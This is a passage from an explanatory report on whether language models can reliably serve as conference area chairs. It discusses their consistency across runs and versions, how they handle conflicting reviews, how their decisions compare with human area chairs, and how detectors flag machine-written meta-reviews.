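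These rates of 95% to 98% suggest that models usually reach the same verdict when given the same text. The area chair's task is harder because she has to weigh several reviews that may conflict, along with a rebuttal and a discussion. A small difference in emphasis could change the outcome in such cases, so a conference would need to repeat the whole procedure on complete review threads before relying on these rates.

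*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aimed to replicate the NeurIPS experiments with language models as the committees. Each of four older models (OpenAI's o1 and o3, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash) compared pairs of papers, with access to AI-written reviews of both. A chess-style rating system turned the results into a ranking, and the top 25% counted as accepted. The study ran each model twice and also compared the models with one another. Decisions were most stable within a company's family of models, and *APRES* concludes that models can be significantly more consistent than human reviewers.

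Running o3 twice measures repeatability, while the human figure of 23% measures agreement between people who had never seen each other's reviews. Comparing models from different companies is fairer. Many of those pairs still disagreed less than the human committees, but some disagreed on more than 37.5% of the papers, the rate expected from two lotteries at this acceptance rate.

### Changing the model

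Different models agree with each other much less than one model agrees with itself across repeated runs, if each model sets its own standard. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers' ratings of the same 150 papers. The strictest reviewer gave at least a weak accept to 7% of the papers, and the most generous to 99%. None of the six came close to ICLR 2026's acceptance rate of 27.4% of valid submissions. They also disagreed about which papers were better. The correlation between two models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

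Two versions of the same product can differ almost as much. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026. On Guo's sample, their acceptance rates were 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, in order of release, while 31% of the human reviews of these papers recommended acceptance. Guo repeated the comparison on 183 randomly drawn submissions, of which the oldest version accepted 62% and the newest 10%. The two versions disagreed on 95 papers, all of which the oldest accepted and the newest rejected.

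Guo tried to close the gap by telling both versions that ICLR accepts about 30% of submissions and that they should rate accordingly. But on the original sample, the newest version stayed at 12% and the oldest rose to 92%. So a conference can't rely on instructions alone to set how strict a model is.

The versions also wrote different critiques, which contributed to the gap. Models rating only the stripped critiques accepted 35 percentage points fewer papers when the critique came from the newest Opus version than when it came from the oldest. Even if a conference never changed its meta-review model, that model would receive harsher reviews and might reject more papers if reviewers started using a newer chatbot to write their reports.

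The models also emphasise different faults. In Guo's sample, Opus 4.7 and later Claude models raised concerns about novelty in 46% to 83% of their reviews, whereas GPT and Gemini models did so in at most 21%. Gemini 4 models reported errors in the mathematics or other technical details in 33% to 62% of their reviews, compared with 8% to 29% for GPT models. The invented paper on shrinking networks has a gap in its proof and resembles an older technique. A recent Claude model would be more likely to criticise the resemblance, while a Gemini 4 model would more likely criticise the gap in the proof.

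A conference could get around the difference in strictness by ignoring a model's verdicts and accepting a fixed share of papers from the top of its ranking. Guo tested this on 56 papers, with the oldest and newest Opus versions each choosing its top 30%, or 17 papers. On average, ties aside, they shared 12.3 choices, so switching versions would have changed about 28% of the acceptances. The two Gemini models gave nearly the same result.

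This is the best evidence that models could be more consistent than committees. A lottery at that acceptance rate would have changed 70% of the choices. The turnover between model versions was about 60% lower than chance, compared with about 35% lower for the NeurIPS committees. But two versions of one company's model are probably less independent of each other than two groups of researchers, and some of the agreement may come from common training. Choosing by rank made the versions agree more with each other but didn't measurably improve the match with the human reviewers' average scores, so it didn't show that they were choosing better papers.

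### Would a single model end the luck of the draw?

Area chairs differ in how strict they are and how they work, so the decision on a borderline paper may depend on which chair handles it. One argument for automated meta-reviews is that if a single model wrote them all, every paper would face the same standard and this luck would disappear.

The NeurIPS experiments can't tell how much luck there is to remove, because the two committees had different reviewers as well as different area chairs. But Cortes and Lawrence also analysed around 6,000 reviewers' scores from 2014, using a model that splits each score into parts:

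score = quality of the paper + generosity of the reviewer + that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper

After adjusting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. In a simulation where committees of three such reviewers accepted the top 23% of papers, two committees had only about 63% of their accepted papers in common. The simulation didn't include area chairs.

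Taken at face value, this means that around 37% of accepted papers would change just because different reviewers were assigned, compared with the 50% that NeurIPS observed. The difference is within the margin of error, since only about 40 accepted papers in 2014 had been judged twice. Replacing the area chairs with a model that mostly followed the reviewers' scores would therefore leave most of this randomness in place. A model that read the paper and overruled bad reviews could remove more of it, but whether that improved decisions would depend on how valid the model's judgments were.

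A language model's output would also depend partly on chance. The model normally chooses each token at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most probable token, and at zero it should never do so. An organiser can therefore make the output almost perfectly repeatable by fixing the model version, the prompt, the temperature and other settings. Small differences may remain with commercial models because providers update their services, as Li, Xiong and colleagues note in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

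Fixing these things means that all papers in a given year face the same procedure, and anyone who wants to check a decision later can run it again. It also prevents the provider from switching to a new version halfway through, which could make the acceptance rate collapse. Guo recommends that conferences fix and report the version, and check any cut-off against current human decisions before using a new version.

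But a verdict can be consistent without being well founded. Suppose a model would accept the invented paper in six runs out of ten when its output is allowed to vary. With the temperature at zero, it may accept the paper every time, which hides how close the decision was. Another wording of the prompt might have produced a rejection every time. In Guo's experiments, removing one sentence that told the models neither to inflate nor to deflate their scores raised the acceptance rates of four models by between 8 and 21 percentage points. Organisers who fix the prompt choose one of many reasonable wordings, and some papers are accepted because of that choice.

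Averaging several runs deals with the randomness more honestly. The score that a model gives a paper in run *i* can be written as

*s*ᵢ = *m* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *m* is the score the paper deserves, *b* is an error that recurs in every run, and *e*ᵢ is the random error of that run. In an average of *k* runs, the random part typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, so five runs leave about 45% of it. The runs also show how much the scores vary, and an area chair could use that to identify the close cases that need her attention. The recurring error *b* stays the same however many runs there are.

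For example, the rebuttal for the invented paper filled the gap in its proof. If the model consistently overlooks this, five runs might produce scores of 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 on the six-point scale for a paper that deserves a 4. The average is 2.4. A hundred more runs would give a more precise estimate of the model's average score, but they wouldn't bring it closer to 4.

Taking a majority vote across a model's runs can make an error more likely. If the model is wrong about a paper in 40% of runs, and the runs are otherwise independent, the majority of five runs is wrong 32% of the time. But if the model is wrong in 60% of runs, the majority is wrong 68% of the time.

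In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, rate 230 papers five times each from their abstracts. Averaging the five ratings improved the ranking of the papers, raising the rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482. But when they accepted every paper rated at least 6, agreement with the correct decisions was only 0.046 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, both for a single rating and for the average of five. The model rated most papers above that cut-off, an error that repeating the ratings didn't correct. Moving the cut-off to match the true rejection rate raised agreement for a single rating to 0.288, but Huang and Zhou could not have learned that rate from the model's ratings.

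Using several different models would remove some errors that only one of them makes, but models also share errors. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which models that read one another's reviews gave more similar ratings, but those ratings came no closer to human ratings.

Repeating the same error also does more damage than making an equal number of scattered ones. Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as a goal in itself. In their example, two committees that both choose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly but make the wrong choices. They suggest that if a conference is going to make mistakes anyway, some variation may be good because it can keep one type of paper from losing out every time. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*,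 Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) raise the related objection that AI reviewers agree with each other too much, which they call a "hivemind effect".

Authors whose paper is rejected by an unsympathetic area chair can now submit it to another conference, where they will probably get a different chair. If both conferences used the same model with the same blind spot, the paper would probably be rejected again for the same reason. The outcome would no longer depend on which area chair the authors got, but resubmitting would be less likely to change it.

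## What can a model do when the reviewers disagree?

A model's blind spots matter most when the reviewers disagree, because a meta-reviewer has little to decide if all four reviews agree. To find out how common disagreement is, Wang and colleagues had a language model extract the opinions from the reviews in ORSum, sort them by aspect and label each one positive, neutral or negative. They counted an aspect as conflicting if it had at least one positive and one negative opinion.

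| Aspect | Papers with opposed opinions | Share of opinions that are negative |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of the field | 64.5% | 49.0% |
| Clarity | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Novelty | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| Soundness | 42.1% | 80.2% |
| Overall quality | 40.4% | 26.5% |
| Compliance with conference rules | 8.0% | 55.6% |

These figures probably overstate how often reviewers contradict each other. When a single reviewer praises the experiments and criticises the proof, this counts as a conflict about soundness, although the two opinions are compatible. Neutral sentences can also be labelled as praise, as in an example that Wang and colleagues publish, where a sentence that only describes the paper's method counts as praise for its novelty.

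Reviewers also tend to write about different things. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a model to break down the reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Each paper typically had seven or eight reviewers across its two committees, who together raised 27 distinct points on average. Of these points, 81% were each raised by only one reviewer. When only Reviewer C asks for a comparison with the strongest existing method, the other three reviewers may still agree that the invented paper needs one.

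### Why reviewers disagree

Sometimes a reviewer has misread the paper. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, sorts 50 conflicts between reviewers and authors by cause. Some reviewers had misunderstood the paper's main idea, and others had missed a formula, setting or result that was in the paper. Pointing to the right passage should settle these cases. The remaining reviewers were wrong about earlier research, for example in claiming that a theorem followed from standard techniques in particular papers, so someone would have to check those papers too.

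Reviewers can still disagree about a fact after they have all read the paper properly. Reviewer D thinks the proof skips a case, and another reviewer may be convinced that it is complete. One of them is wrong, and the only way to find out which is to work through the proof. The number of reviewers on each side is weak evidence at best.

Differences in expertise are harder to spot. Reviewer D recognises an older technique in the paper that the others may not know. The area chair can ask D to name the technique, then ask a specialist to compare it with the paper's method. Expertise also affects how readable a paper seems. *When Reviewers Lock Horn* (2023) examined contradictions between pairs of reviews and found that most concerned clarity. It suggests that reviewers differ in their knowledge of the field, their fluency in English and their interest in the paper. Both reviewers may be right,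 since a paper can be clear to specialists and obscure to everyone else. The area chair then has to decide which readers the paper is for.

Reviewers who agree on all the facts can still apply different standards. The invented method is slightly less accurate than its rival but twice as fast, which one reviewer may consider a good trade and another may not. Even correctness is partly a matter of standards. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) found frequent disagreement among reviewers who were told to assess only scientific correctness. It attributes this to researchers belonging to "schools of thought" that disagree about which methods and assumptions are valid. Rereading the submission can't settle such a dispute, but the conference can set a rule, or someone with authority can choose a side and explain why.

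A model given only the reviews often can't tell these causes apart. The three methods described next handle every conflict the same way, whatever its cause.

### Grouping opinions by aspect

Li, Lau and Hovy (2024), in *A Sentiment Consolidation Framework for Meta-Review Generation*, started from the observation that area chairs don't just count votes. In PeerSum, the dataset that the same three researchers had built for RAMMER, 23.7% of the decisions differed from what a majority vote of the reviewers' ratings would have produced. Their method has five steps:

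1. Extract each judgement from the reviews and the discussion.
2. Label it with its aspect, its direction and strength, and how convincingly the writer justifies it.
3. Group the judgements by aspect.
4. Write a short summary of each group.
5. Write the meta-review from these summaries.

Grouping makes conflicts easier to see because it puts opposing comments on novelty side by side instead of pages apart. It also helped the models of the time a little. Li and colleagues measured how often the sentiments in a generated meta-review matched those that GPT-4 inferred from the reviews and discussion. When GPT-4 wrote the meta-reviews, they matched 57% of the time with a separate prompt for each step and 50% of the time with a simple instruction. Three doctoral students also compared area chairs' meta-reviews with 30 that GPT-4 had written from a single prompt listing the steps, and preferred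 GPT-4's in 73% of cases. Li and colleagues suspect that the students liked GPT-4's even coverage of the aspects. The comparison didn't test whether GPT-4 had settled any dispute correctly.

A fair resolution would depend on how convincing each judgement is, but the label for this is less reliable than the others. Two annotators labelled the same material, and Li and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For official reviews, agreement was 0.84 on the direction and strength of a judgement but 0.40 on how convincing it was. If two trained people often differ on this, a model's label can't be much more than one opinion among several.

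### Adding one review at a time

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, designed their framework to counter two suspected biases. One is anchoring, which in this case means giving too much weight to the first review. The other is conformity, or siding with the majority whether or not it is right. Their framework borrows the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking:

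1. The model extracts the key points from every review.
2. It forms a first view of the paper from the first review alone.
3. It takes the next review and looks for conflicts with its current view. These can be contradictory claims, opposed sentiments or different readings of the same evidence.
4. If it finds none, it merges the new points quickly. Otherwise it rethinks the disputed points, updates its view and checks again, up to five times.
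5. After the last review, it writes the meta-review and the decision.

Chen and colleagues used 50 papers to test for anchoring, estimating how strongly each reviewer's score influenced the decision. The first reviewer's score had a weight of 0.255 when GPT-4o worked from a simple prompt, 0.221 when it used the framework, and 0.193 in the conferences' real decisions. The framework closed a little over half the gap, but with 50 papers a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. A more direct test would be to shuffle each paper's reviews and see whether the verdict changes.

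The conformity test is less informative than it looks. It takes the papers on which the model's verdict matches the majority of reviewers and calculates the share on which the conference also decided that way. The framework raised this share from 0.13 to 0.44 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.25 to 0.50 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Chen and colleagues compare these figures with a human value of 1.00, but the test treats the human decisions as the correct answers, so they would score 1.00 whatever they were. If the majority matched the decision as often as Li and colleagues found in PeerSum, a model that always followed the majority would score about 0.76 and so appear more independent than either model did with the framework.

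In one more encouraging published case, two reviewers gave a paper a 7 and the third gave it a 3. The third reviewer objected that images of 32 by 32 pixels are too small for most practical uses, and that the method ignored how image files encode brightness. With a simple prompt, the model followed the majority and accepted the paper. With the framework, it identified the third reviewer's technical objections and rejected the paper, as the area chair had done. So a model can agree with a lone critic, but one selected example doesn't show how often it does so for good reasons. The framework leaves out rebuttals, so the model could reject a paper over an objection that its authors had already answered.

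The advantage may shrink as models improve. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the sentiments in each generated text matched the area chair's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-3.5, their framework scored 0.56 and sentiment consolidation 0.48. With the stronger GPT-4o, sentiment consolidation scored slightly higher, 0.59 to 0.56.

### Weighting opinions by their support

Wang and colleagues give more influence to well-argued opinions. Their system extracts the reviewers' opinions and has GPT-4o-mini rate each one from 1 to 5 on specificity, rationality, justification and academic plausibility. It then converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, and averages the four results to get the opinion's support, *s*.

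On aspects without a conflict, support makes no difference. On conflicting aspects, an opinion with a support of at least 0.5 gets the full weight of 1. The weight *w* of a weaker opinion depends on how it compares with the weakest opinion on the same aspect, whose support is *s*ₘᵢₙ:

*δ* = (0.5 − *s*) / (0.5 − *s*ₘᵢₙ)

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(1 − *δ*)))

The second formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, and the 5 sets how steep it is. The system then multiplies *w* by a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the whole review. Finally, it gives the opinions and their weights to another language model, with instructions to give more attention to higher-weighted opinions.

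Suppose Reviewer D writes "The proof seems to skip a case" without giving details. GPT-4o-mini might rate this opinion 4 for specificity, 3 for rationality, 1 for justification and 3 for plausibility, so its support is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5) / 4, or 0.4375. The table shows what happens to the opinion's weight, ignoring the review-quality score. It assumes that no other opinion on soundness is weak unless stated.

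| What the reviewers write about soundness | Support of D's complaint | Weight of D's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody praises anything | 0.4375 | 1 |
| Reviewer A praises the experiments in a sentence with a support of 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.50 |
| Reviewer B also writes "Great theory!", with a support of 0 | 0.4375 | 0.99 |
| D adds part of a reason, which raises justification from 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

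In the second row, D's complaint is the only weak opinion, so *δ* is 1 and the weight is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. In the third row, *δ* falls to 0.0625 / 0.5, or 0.125, and the weight rises to 0.99.

A program chair could probably defend the last row to an author. Criticism with a reason should count for more, and any threshold will separate some cases that are almost alike. The chair would find it harder to justify doubling the weight because a model gave one rating of 2 instead of 1.

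The other changes seem indefensible. Praise for the experiments has no bearing on whether the proof is complete, yet it halves the weight of D's complaint. An empty compliment from Reviewer B then restores most of that weight, although B meant to praise the theory. If the authors asked why the complaint had counted so heavily, they would have to be told that it was because another reviewer had written a worse comment.

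The formula also never gives a weight below 0.5, so before the adjustment for review quality, "Great theory!" has half the weight of the best-argued opinion on the paper. Comparing each opinion with a fixed standard would remove the dependence on other reviewers. If *δ* were (0.5 − *s*) / 0.5, D's complaint would get 0.99 whenever soundness was in conflict, whatever B wrote. Wang and colleagues claim only that their formula works in practice, not that it is theoretically optimal.

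The effect of each weight on the verdict is unclear, because the system doesn't calculate the verdict by adding up the weights. It puts them in a prompt, and the model that writes the meta-review may treat 0.50 and 0.99 very differently or almost alike. This makes the verdict harder to explain, even to an author who accepts the formula.

The resulting texts nevertheless did well in the human ratings, which covered 104 papers and also included CGI² and the long prompts. The two annotators, who didn't know which system had written each text, gave Wang and colleagues' method an average of 4.56 out of 5 for recognising disagreement and 4.21 for resolving it. Sentiment consolidation came second on both, with 3.64 and 3.08. Wang and colleagues' texts scored 3.94 for coherence and those of CGI² scored 3.92, so the higher ratings for conflict don't seem to come from smoother prose.

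Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Giving all opinions equal weight reduced the ROUGE-1 score, which measures shared wording with the area chair's text, from 27.9 to 22.7. Using only the support scores, which rate individual opinions, gave 27.4, while using only the scores for whole reviews gave 23.1. The support scores therefore account for most of the gain in shared wording. The reduced versions had no human ratings, so it is unclear how much the weights contributed to the better handling of conflict.

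A more basic problem is that GPT-4o-mini scores opinions without access to the paper, so it can't check whether a well-argued opinion is true. Its scores correlated well with human ratings of 200 opinions (0.71), but the annotators rated the same four qualities as the model. The correlation therefore shows that the model rates arguments roughly as people do, but not that the opinions it scores highly are more often true. A reviewer could also use a chatbot to turn a vague suspicion into a specific, well-organised paragraph, which would probably give it more weight without adding evidence.

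### Watered-down compromises

*AI for Auto-Research* argues that when reviewers fundamentally disagree about a paper's contribution, language models often produce "diluted compromises" instead of taking a defensible position. The survey gives no figures for this, but the example Wang and colleagues chose to illustrate their own method fits the description. Two reviewers thought the submission merely combined existing techniques. The generated meta-review calls the problem interesting and the results strong, then adds that reviewers raised concerns about novelty. It doesn't say whether the combination was new enough to publish, which was the point in dispute.

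The high ratings for resolving disagreement don't rule this out. Wang and colleagues asked their annotators whether a text resolved the conflict coherently and reasonably, and a polite summary of both sides may well pass that test. The procedure in Chen and colleagues' framework may also encourage compromise. The model keeps revising its view until it no longer detects a conflict or reaches the limit of five attempts. It can remove the conflict by finding out which reviewer is right, but also by choosing words vague enough to fit both.

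Whether a compromise is bad depends on why the reviewers disagree. If they disagree about clarity, a meta-review can truthfully state that specialists will follow the paper and others will struggle. But if they disagree about the proof, reporting that some found it convincing and others had concerns gives the authors no new information.

Li and colleagues published an area chair's text that gives an example of a better resolution. Reviewers had called the novelty of a paper on text-based games low or limited, while the authors insisted that both the parts and their combination were new. The area chair wrote that the individual modules were not novel, but that their use for this particular problem was. The area chair judged the two points separately rather than taking a midpoint between the two sides, so the authors could see which of their claims had been accepted.

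A system is more likely to preserve such distinctions if it identifies who disagrees about what before writing. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) uses this approach to summarise conflicting opinions in general. It combines the opinions in an explicit step before writing, because a model that does both at once tends to smooth over differences. An area chair might find the record of that step more useful than the finished prose. It could list each disputed claim, the reviewers who made or contradicted it, and those who didn't mention it.

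### The reviewer who stands alone

The more serious worry is that a system will play down the objection of the one reviewer who has found a fatal flaw. Evidence from outside peer review suggests that models underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) asked people for their opinion on policy questions and whether they thought it differed from that of most Americans. Every model tested represented the self-declared minority less well when summarising 1,000 opinions. A model summarising only four reviews has much more room for each, so the effect may be weaker.

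Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting could underemphasise a dissenting reviewer who has spotted an important flaw. Their method doesn't count votes, which protects a lone reviewer who argues at length. But an expert in a hurry may write a single line about the proof and get half the weight of a colleague who carefully explains why the experiments are good.

The analysis by Liu and colleagues is the best evidence against discounting a claim because only one reviewer made it. They had a model check the reviewers' claims about 101 papers against the papers themselves. Claims that the other committee had also raised were no more likely to be right than claims it hadn't, and the rates at which the papers supported or refuted them differed by less than one percentage point. Since most points come from a single reviewer, a system that favoured shared points would ignore most of the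 criticism without making the rest more accurate.

But a lone critic shouldn't always prevail. Reviewers raise about 22 points per paper that nobody else mentions, and most of these points can't be fatal. Reviewers may not even mean "fatal" literally. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), about the conference now known as NeurIPS, found 349 cases in which a reviewer reported a fatal flaw in one paper but ranked it above another in which they had reported none.

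Some research funders have let a single reviewer overrule the others to fund a proposal. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes how the Danish foundation Villum Fonden has since 2017 let each reviewer in one of its programmes guarantee funding for one proposal per round. This rule is based on the assumption that one reviewer has noticed something valuable that is lost in the average. In the same analysis, 22% of 239 unfunded proposals in a Swiss call had at least one reviewer who voted above the funding line. The data don't show whether those reviewers were right. Letting a lone critic veto a paper would rest on a similar assumption, but a conference can often check a claimed flaw before acting on it.

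### Keeping, returning and checking disputes

The simplest protection is to keep the dissent visible. Wang and colleagues' final prompt instructs the model not to mention reviewers explicitly or use lists, so the text can't easily show that one reviewer raised an objection and three didn't. A conference could drop those instructions. The survey *AI4Research* (2025) describes a "distinctiveness score" that separates points shared between reviews from those unique to one. But an area chair with a dozen papers can't investigate 22 isolated points on each. Someone still has to pick out the points that could change the decision, and if a model does this, it can omit the fatal flaw.

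Alternatively, the system can send a dispute back to the reviewers. The NIPS 2016 analysis proposed that software should look for inconsistencies, and that the area chair or an automatic message should then ask the reviewer to explain them. A language model could extend this from scores to text by asking Reviewer D which case is missing, and asking a reviewer who praised the theorem whether they had checked the proof. The answers would help show whether the disagreement came from a misreading, a real error or different standards, which the model would otherwise have to guess. However, reviewers would have more work late in the process, when some of them already change their scores just to end the exchange.

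When reviewers disagree about something the paper can settle, a model can check the paper. Liu and colleagues had a model label each claim by what would settle it, such as the paper or other literature. About 71% of the claims they then checked were facts or requests that the paper could settle. Their checker, Grok 4.5, could call a claim false only if it quoted a passage of at least eight words against it and a program confirmed that the passage existed. It refuted 18.2% of these claims, upheld 34.1%, and left nearly half undecided. The refuted share may be too high because the checker read the final versions of accepted papers. Most of the refuted claims were that something was missing, and the authors may have added it after the review. A conference could avoid this problem by checking the submitted version.

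In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested such checks against expert judgements of 9,267 review comments on 217 papers. They looked for four kinds of factual error: misunderstanding the paper, overlooking something in it, making claims with no basis in it, and summarising it inaccurately. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on a model that wasn't publicly available, although the paper also reported results with a public one.

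PremiseCheck uses a language model to rewrite a comment as explicit statements about the paper. A cheaper model then estimates whether each statement is true according to the paper, and the comment gets the score of its least plausible statement. Given one comment with a factual error and one without, the system gave the wrong one a lower score in 63% to 69% of cases, depending on the field, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5, reading the whole paper for every comment, did about equally well at roughly twice the cost.

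That is too weak to let a system delete comments, but it can help an area chair decide where to look. In reviews of language-processing papers, reading the three most suspicious comments on each paper would uncover an error in 40% of the papers that had one. *Peerispect* (Ghorbanpour, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool suited to this use. It picks out checkable claims in a review and highlights the relevant evidence in the manuscript, so a person can judge each claim without rereading everything.

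Letting a model reject claims on its own would be risky, because it could dismiss a decisive objection that only one reviewer had raised. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists rated individual criticisms that people and models had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Most of the models' incorrect criticisms came from a limited grasp of a subfield's methods, from losing track of content across long papers and their supplements, or from exaggerating minor issues. A model that checks reviewers' claims could make the first two mistakes as well.

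A false alarm can also harm the reviewer. According to *Sem-Detect* (2026), the ICLR 2026 guidelines treat false claims in a review as a violation of the code of ethics. A conference with such a rule would need a person to confirm any error a model flags.

Searching the text works best for claims that something is missing. It can show that the invented paper lacks a comparison, but not that a step in its proof fails. More specialised tools might help with that. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) present SKEPTHICAL, a system that checks mathematics with computer algebra, numerical claims by running code, and claims about other work by retrieving the cited papers. They built it to find errors in papers, but the same tools could test a reviewer's objection. If the tools confirmed that the proof skipped a case, Reviewer D's objection would count even if D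 were outnumbered or had explained it poorly. However, no calculation could confirm or refute D's later remark that the theorem adds little.

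## Do models accept and reject the same papers as area chairs?

A model's verdict on a paper can be compared with the area chair's. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean made this comparison for papers submitted to ICLR 2025. They used GPT-4o, which is old by now, because they suspected that the newer GPT-5 had been trained on the original reviews, which ICLR publishes for both accepted and rejected papers.

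The researchers told GPT-4o that it was an area chair, explained ICLR's rating and confidence scales, and asked it to answer 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) based on the reviews alone. They didn't tell it what share of submissions ICLR accepts. Of 300 papers drawn at random, their authors had withdrawn 70 before a decision. Area chairs had accepted 107 of the remaining 230. GPT-4o accepted 44, all of which the area chairs had also accepted.

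| | Area chair accepted | Area chair rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o accepted | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| GPT-4o rejected | 63 | 123 | 186 |
| Total | 107 | 123 | 230 |

GPT-4o and the area chairs agreed on 167 papers (72.6%), accepting 44 and rejecting 123. Rejecting every paper would have matched the area chairs' decisions on 123 papers (53.5%). On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's decisions score 0.43.

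GPT-4o accepted only 44 of these papers and the area chairs accepted 107, so it could match their decisions on at most 167 papers, which it did. All its mismatches were papers that it rejected and the area chairs accepted, many of them borderline. The invented paper on shrinking networks, with scores of 5, 4, 3 and 4 after the rebuttal, could easily be one of these. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have chosen the same papers as the area chairs if it had also accepted 107. The area chairs accepted all 44 papers that GPT-4o accepted, but with a sample this small, its true error rate on acceptances could still be up to about 7%.

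Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model lacked context for the scores. ICLR labels an 8 "accept, good paper", but researchers generally take it to mean a very good paper. Although GPT-4o rejected most papers as an area chair, it was lenient as a reviewer. When the researchers had it review ICLR 2025 papers, it rated almost all of them 6 or 7 out of 10, whatever the human reviewers thought of them, and a 6 is above the acceptance threshold.

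The match rate also depends on which papers are in the test. If the 70 withdrawn papers had counted as rejections and GPT-4o had rejected them all, its match rate would have risen to 79.0% with no change in its verdicts on the other 230. Rejecting every paper would then have scored 64.3%. A match rate of 80% in one experiment may therefore be less impressive than 73% in another.

### Would the average score have done better?

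A conference could also predict decisions without a language model, by accepting every paper whose average score is above some cut-off. Sharma and colleagues didn't report how this rule would have done on their 230 papers. They tested a simpler rule on ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025, accepting a paper if a single human reviewer rated it above 5, which matched 77.7% of final decisions. But ICLR accepted about 31% of the papers in that larger collection, so rejecting every paper would have matched about 69% of decisions.

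*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) has the closest figures on how well a paper's average score predicts the decision, from ICLR 2019 and 2021. A randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average than a randomly chosen rejected one about 95.5% of the time. In 2019, the conference accepted all 43 papers with an average of at least 7.5 and rejected 204 of the 205 with an average of 4 or less. If the averages of accepted and rejected papers followed two bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off score would match about 88% of decisions.

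That is well above GPT-4o's 72.6%, so GPT-4o was probably worse at reproducing decisions than a cut-off on the average score would have been. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o, because choosing the best cut-off requires knowing the decisions, or at least the acceptance rate. It also involves other years. But a model that only reproduces the average score adds nothing to it. Papers on which area chairs departed from the scores are more informative, because to match those decisions a model has to find something in the text that the scores don't show.

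### Area chairs who write with a model

Sharma and colleagues also examined the meta-reviews that area chairs actually submitted. Up to 49% of those from ICLR 2025 showed signs of substantial text generated by language models, compared with about 27% of the reviews and 3% of the papers.

The researchers tested whether papers with flagged meta-reviews were accepted more often than other papers. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of acceptance from several factors at once, to ICLR papers from 2024 and 2025. The regression accounted for each paper's average rating, how much its reviewers disagreed and its research area. The coefficient for a flagged meta-review was +0.214, so a paper with one had about 1.24 times (e^0.214) the odds of acceptance of a paper with the same scores and an unflagged meta-review. If the unflagged paper had a 50% chance of acceptance, the flagged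 one would have a 55% chance. This difference is small, equivalent to raising the average rating by about 0.06 points.

Area chairs whose text looked machine-assisted were slightly more generous than their colleagues, while GPT-4o on its own was much stricter. Sharma and colleagues conclude that area chairs don't simply let the model decide. This is plausible, but it assumes that the area chairs' tools would have been as strict as GPT-4o was with this prompt. An area chair who uploaded the paper and asked for an opinion might have got a much more favourable answer.

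The regression can't show that using a model makes area chairs more generous, because they chose when to use one. Sharma and colleagues offer two other explanations. Area chairs may use a model for acceptances, where a summary is often enough, and write rejections themselves because these need more detailed criticism. Lenient area chairs may also be keener to use a model. In both cases, the same papers would have been accepted without it. The scores also leave out much of what an area chair knows, such as whether a rebuttal was convincing, and that knowledge could affect both her decision and how she writes it up.

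### What the detector measures

The detector looks only at how often words occur. It treats each text as a mixture of two vocabularies,

(1 − *α*) × human vocabulary + *α* × model vocabulary

and finds the value of *α* that fits best. Sharma and colleagues flagged a meta-review if *α* was above 0.15. This can reveal that model-like wording is becoming more common across thousands of texts. It can't show whether an area chair asked a model for a verdict, had it draft the text after she had decided, or had it correct her English.

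The word frequencies come from abstracts of computer science papers and a language model's paraphrases of them, rather than from meta-reviews. Abstracts emphasise a paper's merits, as favourable meta-reviews do, so the detector might be more likely to flag praise than criticism. That alone could produce a link between flagged text and acceptance. Meta-reviews are also short, which makes *α* less certain for any one of them.

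Detectors often disagree. *Sem-Detect* compares two of them on the reviews of about 600 papers from ICLR 2026. One classified 5% of the reviews as fully machine-written and 61% as refined by a model. For the other, EditLens, the figures were 24% and 32%. The two were closer on whether a model had been involved at all (66% and 56%) than on what it had done, which matters most for a meta-review. ICLR told its area chairs about a review only if two detectors classified it as entirely machine-written, and asked the chairs to treat that classification as one sign of the review's quality.

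The choice of detector can also affect what researchers conclude. Sharma and colleagues found that flagged reviews gave ratings about a quarter of a point higher than other reviews. *MELD* (2026), which introduces another detector, found almost no difference in ratings. Among papers with similar ratings, it also found no consistent link between the share of flagged reviews and acceptance. These results are about reviews, but they are a good reason to repeat the meta-review analysis with a second detector.

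### An interval that is too narrow

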